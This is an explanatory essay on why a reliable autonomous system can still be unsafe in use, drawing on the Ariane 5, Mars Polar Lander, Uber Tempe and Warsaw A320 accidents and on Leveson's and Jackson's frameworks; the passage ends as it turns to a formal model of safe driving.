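# The safety of an autonomous system in itself and its safety in a real environment

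## What is the difference between a system without failures and a system that is safe in use?

An autonomous system is a combination of software, machines and people that can act with little or no human supervision. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs, lists driverless cars, delivery robots, underwater vehicles and aircraft autopilots as examples. A system is free from failure if it does what its designers specified. It is safe in operation if harm stays acceptably low where and while people use it. The people who build such systems must achieve both, because a system can be free from failure and still be unsafe in operation. For example, software with a good record on another vehicle caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket.

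### Ariane 5

Europe's new Ariane 5 launcher first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at a height of about 3,700 metres, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures which way the rocket points and how it moves.

Ariane 5 carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other broke. The design came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. Alignment has no purpose after liftoff, but on Ariane 4 the engineers had let it run for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that, after a late hold in the countdown, the launch team could restart without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. The feature had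 been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it. The Board's guess was that the engineers kept it because they did not want to change software that worked.

The alignment software computed a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed well below that limit. Ariane 5 accelerated harder and flew a different path, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the sequence, the number exceeded the limit. The processor raised an exception, the signal that it cannot carry out an instruction. The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the details and shutting down the processor. The backup unit shut down first, and the active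 unit, which ran the same code and measured the same motion, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer processed the active unit's last output, a diagnostic pattern, as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Something did go wrong inside Ariane 5's software, and the Board blamed "specification and design errors". But the same conversion had flown on Ariane 4 without trouble. The engineers had found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the processor's workload under 80 percent and believed that the three had either physical limits or a large margin. For the variable that overflowed, this was true on Ariane 4's flight path but not on Ariane 5's. Nobody checked, because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.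 The supplier rigorously tested the unit against heat, vibration and similar conditions, beyond the levels required for Ariane 5, but never tested it against Ariane 5's flight path.

The duplicate unit did not help either, because redundancy guards against random breakage, whereas two copies of one program respond to the same unforeseen number in the same way. The Board described the result as the switch-off of "two still healthy critical units of equipment". *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, accepted all the recommendations, including putting trajectory data into specifications and identifying every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it receives.

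### Two questions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who has worked on software and accidents for about 40 years, argued in a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM that the same software can be safe in one system and unsafe in another. The guidance software was perfectly safe in Ariane 4, she wrote, but it led to an explosion in Ariane 5. She also compared firing a gun in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, with doing the same in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is the same and equally reliable in both places, but firing it in the mall is far more dangerous.

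A system has no failures if it does what its designers specified, which an engineer can check using the system and the specification. To judge whether it is safe in use, meaning that harm stays acceptably low where it runs, the engineer also needs to know who and what is nearby. Work on the specification alone will not provide that information.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes system requirements from safety requirements, using a driverless car as an example. The system requirement is that the car shall get into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that the car shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reaches its lane meets the system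 requirement even if it cuts somebody off each time. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system that meets its intent as safe, when the harm may come from the intent itself.

### The terms

A *fault* is a defect in a part or a program, and a *failure* is the resulting departure from specified behaviour. Suppose that one line of a delivery robot's code misreads the wheel sensor on slopes. That line is a fault, but it may have no effect for months while the robot stays on flat ground. When the robot rolls downhill at 9 km/h, above its specified maximum of 6 km/h, it has failed. Most faults never cause a failure. Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2019) note in *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* that only a fraction of hardware faults corrupt any data, and that only some of the corrupted data changes the system's observable behaviour.

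Researchers disagree about whether a system that follows a bad specification has failed. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson holds that a part which meets its requirements has not failed, however poor the requirements. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system follows a specification that did not adequately describe its function. Leveson's usage better separates whether a system has failed from whether it is safe, because the wider usage makes much harmful behaviour a failure by definition.

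*Reliability* is the probability that a system performs as specified for a given time under given conditions. Engineers often express it through the mean time between failures. If a delivery robot fails at random at a constant rate, on average once every 8,000 hours, its chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without a failure is e^(−8/8000), or about 99.9 percent. That figure applies only under the specified conditions, such as dry pavement, and not on ice. Leveson makes the same point with the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

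*Harm* is injury to people and, in the broader definitions, damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm in some surroundings. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that goes too fast while not recognising pedestrians. A bug in the speed controller, worn brakes or a wrong prediction from the program that detects people can put the robot in that state. The hazard often causes no harm because nobody is in the way.

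*Risk* is the probability of harm combined with its severity. In a hypothetical example, the robot enters the hazardous state once in 1,000 trips. When it does, a pedestrian is in its path one time in 10,000 on a closed industrial site and one time in ten outside a school at the end of the day. The probability of a collision per trip is then one in 10 million at the industrial site and one in 10,000 at the school, so the same robot is 1,000 times as likely to hit someone at the school. Severity also depends on the surroundings. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, compares a robot that spills water in a laboratory with one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance.

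The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions an automated system is designed for. For a driverless car, it might be city streets in daylight, below 60 km/h, without snow. An *open environment* is one that nobody can fully specify at design time; the standard example is the public road. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a hypothetical car whose training images included too few people in yellow clothing. Its software might not classify a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. There is little reason to expect the data a system meets on an open road to come from the same distribution as its training and test data, yet developers often assume it will. Engineers call this the closed-world assumption.

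A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. For the delivery robot, the claim might be that it will not injure pedestrians on one particular campus, supported by brake tests, a hazard analysis and the records of a field trial. If the operator moves the robot to a crowded night market, the safety case no longer applies, even though the brake tests are still valid.

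### Four combinations

Safety and reliability, Leveson writes, are different properties, and neither implies or requires the other. That leaves four combinations.

| | Safe in use | Unsafe in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | A delivery robot that keeps to its specified speed and routes on a campus that suits them | A chemical plant that makes its product without interruption and releases toxic material into the surroundings |
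| **Unreliable** | A delivery robot that halts several times a day for no good reason and hurts nobody | A driverless car whose brakes fail now and then in city traffic |

The campus robot and the car with bad brakes fit the intuition that reliability and safety go together. They often do, since fewer mistakes usually mean fewer chances of an accident. But reliable parts can add up to an unsafe whole, and accidents in which no part fails are common enough. Leveson's chemical plant shows that even a system that is reliable as a whole can be unsafe. The plant's purpose is to produce chemicals, and avoiding harm to the neighbours is a constraint on how it does that. It can therefore fulfil its purpose and still harm them. Reliability of the whole guarantees safety only if safety is the system's sole purpose, and even air traffic control has to move a lot of aircraft as well as keep them apart.

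The halting robot is harmless, though it is a poor product. Designers sometimes choose this behaviour, making a machine stop at the slightest doubt and accepting the lost deliveries. Making a system more reliable can also make it less safe. In an example that *Safety* takes from Leveson, thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage is greater. A relief valve on a tank with thinner walls may protect people better.

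Whether a halted robot is harmless depends on where it halts. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped in situations they could not handle, which was cautious with regard to collisions but obstructed emergency crews. Emergency responders in the city reported at least 55 incidents of various kinds of robotaxi interference, a count that the fire department later raised to 74. None of these incidents definitively led to injury, but a car is not in a safe state if it has stopped where it blocks a fire engine.

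### What changes without an operator

People can also be unreliable and safe. Leveson notes that many operators have prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that did not fit the circumstances, whereas the operators in the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island did what they had been trained to do. Most machines have had a human operator who could judge whether the design suited the conditions. For example, a manufacturer built a car that worked as designed, and the driver decided whether to take it out in freezing fog.

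Engineering definitions of safety have relied on a human operator more than they made explicit. Koopman and Widen observe that these definitions limit safety to a defined set of conditions and leave it to a human to keep the machine within them, as a pilot should avoid extreme weather. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, deals with malfunctions, while a companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" deals with shortcomings in a system that has not broken. ISO 26262 grades each hazard partly by its "controllability", roughly the chance that the people involved can still prevent the harm. This grade is hard to assign when nobody is driving.

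Koopman and Widen list four jobs that a human driver used to do and that now fall to the system or the organisation that runs it. The driver coped with objects and events that no designer had foreseen. The driver also noticed when conditions exceeded what the car could handle, such as a cloudburst on a day with a sunny forecast. The third job was to take account of everyone else on the road. For example, a driver who saw a large fire a few blocks ahead might take another street to keep clear of the fire engines. Finally, the driver was accountable to the law and to ordinary ideas of decent conduct.

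Some of this work can be done on board. Stopping is the simpler part, though stopping well in traffic is complicated. Recognising when to stop is harder, because training may never have taught the software to register the feature of the scene that matters. The software may correctly classify yellow tape around an emergency scene as a flimsy strip of plastic that poses no threat of collision, and the car then drives through it. In more confined settings, designers can at least prepare for particular problems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspection drone meant to keep people out of underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land without help. The same report describes a triage robot for emergency departments that suggests diagnoses but leaves the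 final judgement to a clinician, which keeps the human safeguard in place.

The organisation is responsible for the rest. Its staff decide which streets the vehicles may enter and when the weather is too bad for them to leave the depot, and they can send guidance to a stranded car from a remote centre. Koopman and Widen regard remote help as an interim measure, since a large fleet makes economic sense only if such interventions are rare. Replacing people with AI also gives developers more to prove. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), they have to argue that the system will meet its safety standards by itself, throughout its working life and under all anticipated conditions, even though its surroundings may be underspecified or unknown at design time.

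Koopman and Widen concede that human drivers also make every kind of mistake in their catalogue of robotaxi incidents. Humans are also often only partly removed from the system. Leveson notes that "unmanned" aircraft usually have a controller on the ground. But a definition that covers only "a given environment" is incomplete until someone or something is responsible for keeping the system in that environment. Koopman and Widen would delete "a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, and would let the writers of a safety case assign that responsibility to human operators only where such operators exist.

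## How can a system cause harm when nothing in it has failed?

After an accident, investigators tend to look for the part that broke. Nancy Leveson thinks this habit rests on the mistaken assumption that accidents come from component failures, and that reliable components, or good plans for their breakdown, will prevent them. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she grants that this was true of fairly simple electromechanical machines. Their designers could think through how the parts would affect one another, and thorough tests could remove design errors before anyone used the machine. Systems full of software are too complex for designers to understand in this way.

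Her book separates two types of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts break, perhaps in sequence, and engineers usually treat these failures as random. In a component interaction accident, every part may meet its own requirements while the combination does harm. The design error behind this second type has little to do with chance and can cause the same harm whenever the same circumstances recur.

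### Safety as a problem of control

In *Safety-III*, a paper on healthcare and other complex systems, Leveson traces hazards to inadequate control. She wants investigators to ask why the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations that should have prevented a loss did not prevent it. Conventional investigators follow a chain of failures back to a root cause, but Leveson denies that root causes exist.

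Control here means keeping behaviour within safe limits, and those limits usually concern the whole system. In an example from her book, a train's automatic doors must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere if passengers have to get out in an emergency. Even if the door motor never breaks, the designers still have to resolve this conflict for the train as a whole by deciding what counts as an emergency and who may override the platform rule.

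### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars in December 1999 and made no radio contact after its descent. It was meant to slow down with rocket engines, land on legs that unfolded on the way down, and switch the engines off once it was on the ground. A signal from the legs indicated to the onboard software that the lander had touched down.

*Engineering a Safer World* describes what probably happened next. As the legs unfolded, they produced brief spurious signals. This noise was expected, so the legs had not malfunctioned. The software engineers had learned from the system's designers that such signals would indicate a landing, and they wrote the software accordingly. The software therefore treated the noise as touchdown and shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. The Los Angeles Times, in *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, put the lander's height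 at shutdown at about 130 feet (40 metres) and its speed on impact at about 50 mph (80 km/h).

The legs and the software both met their requirements. The designers had not considered how unfolding the legs might affect the engine-control software. The control system had to keep the engines running until the lander was down, but the software that could stop them was using false information.

The lander sent no measurements during its descent, so investigators could never know for certain what had happened, SpaceRef reported, although repeated ground tests supported this explanation. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the NASA laboratory responsible for the mission, examined dozens of possible causes. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board judged several plausible, including premature engine shutdown,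 loss of control during descent, and ground too rough for the landing gear. An outside panel thought a premature shutdown almost certain. The case strongly illustrates Leveson's argument, but it is a reconstruction, and the death in Tempe left far better records.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

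The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added eight radars, eleven cameras, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software, which was still in development. The software drove only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. Uber permitted tests on city streets, in darkness and at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), and the car was within these limits. Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

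Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The car could have stopped in 2.1 seconds at full braking. But the software braked for an object only if it predicted that the object would be in the car's path, and its predictions about her were wrong until just before the impact.

To predict an object's path, the software first classed the object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then assigned a goal typical of that class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to work out a path. If the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

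| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
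| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

She was walking steadily across the road the whole time, but the software never classed her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her class, it discarded the evidence of her sideways movement. Even the correct class might not have been enough, because the designers had made no provision for jaywalkers. The software could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk, and it gave them no explicit goal elsewhere. It might still have used her speed and direction to predict that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classed her as a pedestrian.

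With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had designed this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. During the pause the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator got no alert when the pause began. Afterwards the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. It could no longer do so, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. It struck the woman at about 39 mph.

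The brakes could have slowed the car much more. When the software registered the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police tests found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres from its speed at the time. Brakes need a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

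The operator could have prevented the crash as well. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up again with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the collision. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

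In the Tempe crash, the machine followed its design, but the operator broke the rules. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely goes wrong, and noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. About five months before the crash, it had also removed the second operator from each car. The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's conduct and Arizona's insufficient supervision of tests.

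Leveson would object to singling out one probable cause, but the rest of the NTSB's analysis fits her account well. The software, the operator, the supervisors and the state each had some power to control the hazard. If the operator had followed instructions more closely, the woman would probably have survived, but Uber would still have been running cars that could not anticipate a jaywalker and that relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

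### Four kinds of cause

Accidents like these have causes of four kinds, which often overlap.

A system can cause harm when parts that each work as intended interact badly. On Mars Polar Lander, the legs produced normal noise and the software responded correctly to a touchdown signal. Inspecting either one alone would not have revealed the danger, which was that the software could mistake the noise for a touchdown signal.

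A system can meet its specification and still cause harm if the specification omits something important. Uber did not prepare its software for jaywalkers, although it knew about them and trained its operators to deal with them. Its operators had met people crossing between crosswalks, and its training course used motorised dummies to rehearse such encounters. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath, although signs told pedestrians not to cross. The Ariane 5 project similarly left the rocket's trajectory out of a specification.

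A system can cause harm when its sensing or prediction reaches its limit, even if nothing has failed. The sensors in Tempe detected the woman at a good distance, but the software could not classify her consistently. Classifying objects from sensor data is hard, and a program can make mistakes without a defect in its code. Uber expected such mistakes and designed the one-second pause to keep the car from braking for hazards that did not exist, but the pause made the response worse when the hazard was real.

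People can also use a system in conditions its designers did not have in mind. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, was not on its normal route. The port's loading ramp had not been designed for ships of its type and could not reach one of its decks at high spring tide, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. To keep to the schedule, the first officer returned to the wheelhouse before departure. Normally he would have stayed to make sure the doors were closed, though *Engineering a Safer World* notes that leaving them early was common practice. Each of these steps dealt with a local difficulty, but together they took the ship well outside the operation its designers had planned for.

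In Tempe, the car was on a permitted road at a permitted speed, but Uber had designed its emergency response to rely on an attentive operator. The operator was not paying attention, and nothing in the car checked whether she was. Whether to call this misuse of the car or a bad specification is partly a matter of taste. The classification is useful mainly because it helps engineers decide whether to examine the connections between parts, the written requirements, the software's abilities, or the conditions of use.

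### Why redundancy and more reliable parts are not enough

Even a leg sensor that never broke would have sent the spurious signal to the Mars lander's software. A second computer running the same software would also have shut the engines down, just as the backup unit on Ariane 5 stopped for the same reason as the main one. Better parts can help with limits of perception. A classifier with new abilities might well have saved the woman in Tempe, but making the old one less likely to break down would not have.

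Redundancy can also create hazards. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. Its builders had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued from such cases that accidents are inevitable in some systems, because their parts interact in too many unforeseeable ways and problems spread too quickly from one part to the next. He thought that safety devices only add to the complexity, and that nobody should build such a system if an accident in it would be catastrophic.

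Dulac and colleagues accept most of Perrow's case against redundancy but reject his conclusion, because redundancy is the only remedy he considers. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or separate parts so that trouble in one does not spread. Plugs that fit only the right sockets prevent wiring mistakes without adding a device that could itself go wrong. Protection also does not always require a complete list of causes. A ship can carry lifeboats even though nobody has predicted every way it might sink. These examples are a good answer to Perrow's claim that safety measures always add complexity, but they do not show that simpler designs will be available for every system people want. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler designs can "usually" achieve the same basic goals, and that somebody must then decide how much risk the remaining benefits justify.

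The Tempe investigation at first seems to contradict their low opinion of redundancy, since the NTSB repeatedly called for more layers of it. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's installation switched both off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results call for some caution because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the system could detect pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed at the time. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed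 considerably before hitting it.

A second system that worked differently from Uber's would have helped. A second copy of Uber's software would have lost track of the woman at the same moments, but Volvo's braking did not depend on Uber's classifications or one-second pause, so it would not necessarily have made the same mistake.

Even this backup was difficult to add. Volvo and Uber had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. The backup became usable only after the crash, when Uber moved its radars to another frequency and the companies agreed on which system would take priority in which circumstances.

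Uber also changed the behaviour it had specified. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians who cross anywhere. It no longer paused before emergency braking, and it would brake to soften a collision it could not avoid. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber reported no increase in false alarms from removing the pause, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, which makes false alarms easier to avoid.

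A similar argument applies to organisations. Some researchers study "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, hoping that others can copy their safety records. Dulac and colleagues reply that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept wide gaps between aircraft, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. They add that employees can do their jobs very reliably and still compromise safety if the job is to meet a production target or a launch date. A long run without accidents may even make matters worse. Leveson argues that people take it as evidence that the risk has fallen, when only their perception of it has changed.

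### Does every accident count as a failure?

The Los Angeles Times blamed the loss of Mars Polar Lander on a "software flaw", and most people would say that a driverless car that kills a pedestrian has failed. Avižienis and colleagues give this usage a respectable technical basis with their wider definition of failure. They judge a system by its function, meaning what people intend it to do, and not only by its written specification. Nobody intended the lander to drop the last 40 metres or the car to keep going towards a woman in the road, so both systems failed on this definition, and calling either event an accident without a failure starts to seem like only a choice of words.

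The objection has some force. Leveson's narrower definition makes it easy for a manufacturer to say that its product worked as specified, as though that settled the matter. She also accepts the odd consequence that nothing a system does can count as a failure if nobody has specified or assumed any requirements. This makes the definition awkward to apply to software that learns from examples, whose designers never fully specified what it should do.

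To apply the wider definition, an engineer has to find out whether the specification describes the function adequately. This requires knowing what people need from the system and what it will encounter. Comparing the product with the specification can't provide that knowledge. For Uber's car, the engineer had to know that people cross North Mill Avenue between the crosswalks. Applying the wider definition therefore already means judging a system by its effects in the world. The definition uses "failure" for both a product that departs from its specification and a specification that is inadequate, but the engineer still has to check for each separately, with different evidence.

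Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish reliability, which they define as "continuity of correct service", from safety, which they define as the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment. By service they mean a system's behaviour as its users perceive it. The woman in Tempe was part of the car's environment, not one of its users. A car could serve its passengers well, with a smooth and punctual ride, while endangering pedestrians.

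The word "failure" would no longer help anyone prevent accidents if "harm nobody" were part of every machine's function, because every accident would then be a failure by definition. Uber's engineers could have tested the car for years and found that it handled jaywalkers as specified.

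## What must be true of the surroundings for a correct system to be safe?

Uber's specification would have suited a city where people cross the road only at crosswalks, but people in Tempe also cross elsewhere. "People cross only at crosswalks" is an environment assumption, a statement about the surroundings that must be true for a correct system to be safe. Every machine that acts on the world depends on such assumptions, though its designers do not always write them down.

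### Facts, specification and requirement

Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains how such statements fit together with the specification of a machine. He developed the scheme with Pamela Zave, another software researcher. It starts with the customer's requirements, and Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to these. For example, a customer who orders a control system for a lift wants the lift to come when a passenger presses the button. This requirement concerns floors, doors and passengers, and the customer can express it without mentioning a computer.

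The computer interacts directly with this environment only by switching the lift motor on and off and reading a few sensors in the shaft. A specification, in Jackson's sense, may refer only to these commands and sensor readings. Whether the lift then arrives at the right floor depends on how the motor, the cables and the car behave.

The scheme therefore has three kinds of statement. W stands for facts about the world, which are true whatever the machine does. S is the specification, which lays down what the machine must do at its points of contact with the world. R is the requirement, the state of affairs that the customer wants. Jackson, who writes E for environment where others write W, relates them like this:

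W, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that R follows logically from the statements to its left. If W is true and the machine does what S requires, the customer gets R. Jackson insists that R follow from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment, so anything else the argument relies on has to go into W.

In his lift example, a sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car coasts up another 8 inches after the motor stops. Both facts belong to W. The specification requires the machine to switch the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on. The car then stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, and passengers can step out safely.

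Now suppose that the machinery wears and the car coasts for 12 inches. The program still switches the motor off at the right moment, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor, where people will trip. An engineer who checks the program again will find nothing wrong, because it still meets S, and a proof that it does would still be valid. But W is now false, so meeting S no longer guarantees R.

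Jackson values the scheme partly because it divides the work. Programmers can build the machine from S without knowing anything about lifts, while people who know lifts can examine W and R without reading the program. This division is also dangerous, because each group may believe the other has checked whether W is true. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) still teach the scheme to students, as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula, in *A reference model for requirements engineering*.

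Some statements in W are more reliable than others. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde separates laws of nature, which always hold, from hypotheses and from expectations about people. His example is an automatic handbrake. One hypothesis is that nobody uses it below −50 °C. Drivers are also expected to press the accelerator when they want to set off, which the software cannot enforce. Suppose the software releases the handbrake whenever the engine speeds up, because its designers take this as a sign that the driver wants to leave. The engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so a car waiting on a hill could roll away.

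### The landing at Warsaw

Jackson explains the scheme with a simplified example of an airliner landing. Reverse thrust directs the engines' exhaust forwards to slow an aircraft on the ground, but it would be very dangerous in flight, so the designers want the software to control when the pilots can use it.

- **R:** reverse thrust is available when, and only when, the aircraft is moving along the runway.
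- **S:** the software makes reverse thrust available when, and only when, the wheel sensors send pulses.
- **W:** the sensors send pulses when, and only when, the wheels are turning, and the wheels turn when, and only when, the aircraft is moving along the runway.

R follows from W and S. But on a flooded runway, a tyre can ride up on the water and slide without turning (aquaplaning). W is then false. The software still satisfies S, but it withholds reverse thrust from an aircraft that is moving along the runway and badly needs it.

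The real landing took place on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board came into Warsaw in a storm. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes a more complicated logic, in which each of the aircraft's three means of braking had its own condition.

| Device | How it slows the aircraft | Condition for use |
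|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Panels rise from the wings and destroy lift, which puts weight on the wheels | Both main landing-gear legs compressed, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | The engines push backwards | Both main legs compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The brakes slow the wheels | The wheels on both main legs turning at more than 80 percent of a reference speed that a computer works out |

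Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, near the runway, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal. The control tower told them the wind was from ahead and to the right, but a weather front was passing and the wind had shifted behind them. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10.

The pilot had lowered the right wing to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots (315 km/h). He tried the wheel brakes at once, but they did not work, and he asked the other pilot to help. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. Nine seconds passed before the left leg carried enough weight for the system to register a landing, and by then only 1,275 metres of runway remained. The spoilers and reversers deployed, and the wheel brakes began to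 work about four seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h) and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One of the pilots and one passenger died.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, explained why the aircraft took so long to meet any of the conditions. He estimated that when the nosewheel came down, the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed just under 59. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 that the two main legs needed between them. With so little weight on them, the worn tyres slid on the standing water and did not spin up, so the conditions that depended on wheel speed were not met either. The spoilers would have destroyed the lift and pressed the wheels onto the runway, but the software kept them retracted until the wheels were pressing on the runway or spinning.

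The assumption in W for the spoilers was roughly that an aircraft that has landed will soon either compress both main legs or spin up the wheels on both. This is true of nearly every landing, but in this one it was false for nine seconds. The Main Commission found that the aircraft was serviceable, and nothing in its findings suggests that the braking logic departed from its specification.

Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, traces the delay to the difference between a condition in the world and the value that represents it in the computer. The aircraft was on the runway, but the sensors had not detected this. He recommends that engineers give the two separate names, such as "touchdown" and "sensed touchdown", so that nobody confuses them. Jackson describes a similar problem in the accident at Three Mile Island, where a control panel indicator showed that a valve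 was shut when it was open. The indicator responded to the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not to the valve's position.

The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and said that the aircraft's design had also limited the use of its brakes. Leyman saw little use in looking for a single cause, and his calculations support him. A logic that accepted one main leg and the nosewheel, as on the larger Airbus A330 and A340, would have stopped the aircraft in 2,745 metres, just inside the runway. He also quotes 2,510 metres, but he reaches that figure only by removing the aquaplaning as well. Landing at the highest speed and tailwind that Lufthansa's manual allowed would also have stopped the aircraft in time, in 2,225 metres.

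Leyman estimated that the braking logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add 20 knots if they expected windshear, which left a margin of three knots. Airbus's own manual allowed 15. The aircraft approached at 29 knots above normal. So W, the conditions that must hold in the surroundings, included a limit on the pilots' approach speed, and nobody could tell whether the braking logic was safe without knowing how fast the airline let them land.

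An engineer can respond to a false W by changing the machine or by making W true. The Main Commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers, which would change the machine. An override adds the risk that a crew could deploy these devices in the air. Leyman had heard informally that Lufthansa took the other approach for a time, advising pilots to use less flap in extreme weather so that the wings would produce less lift after touchdown.

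### How far should a car stay behind the one in front?

The design of a driverless car relies on assumptions about other road users as well as the weather. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, tried to define careful driving precisely enough for engineers to prove that a car drives carefully.

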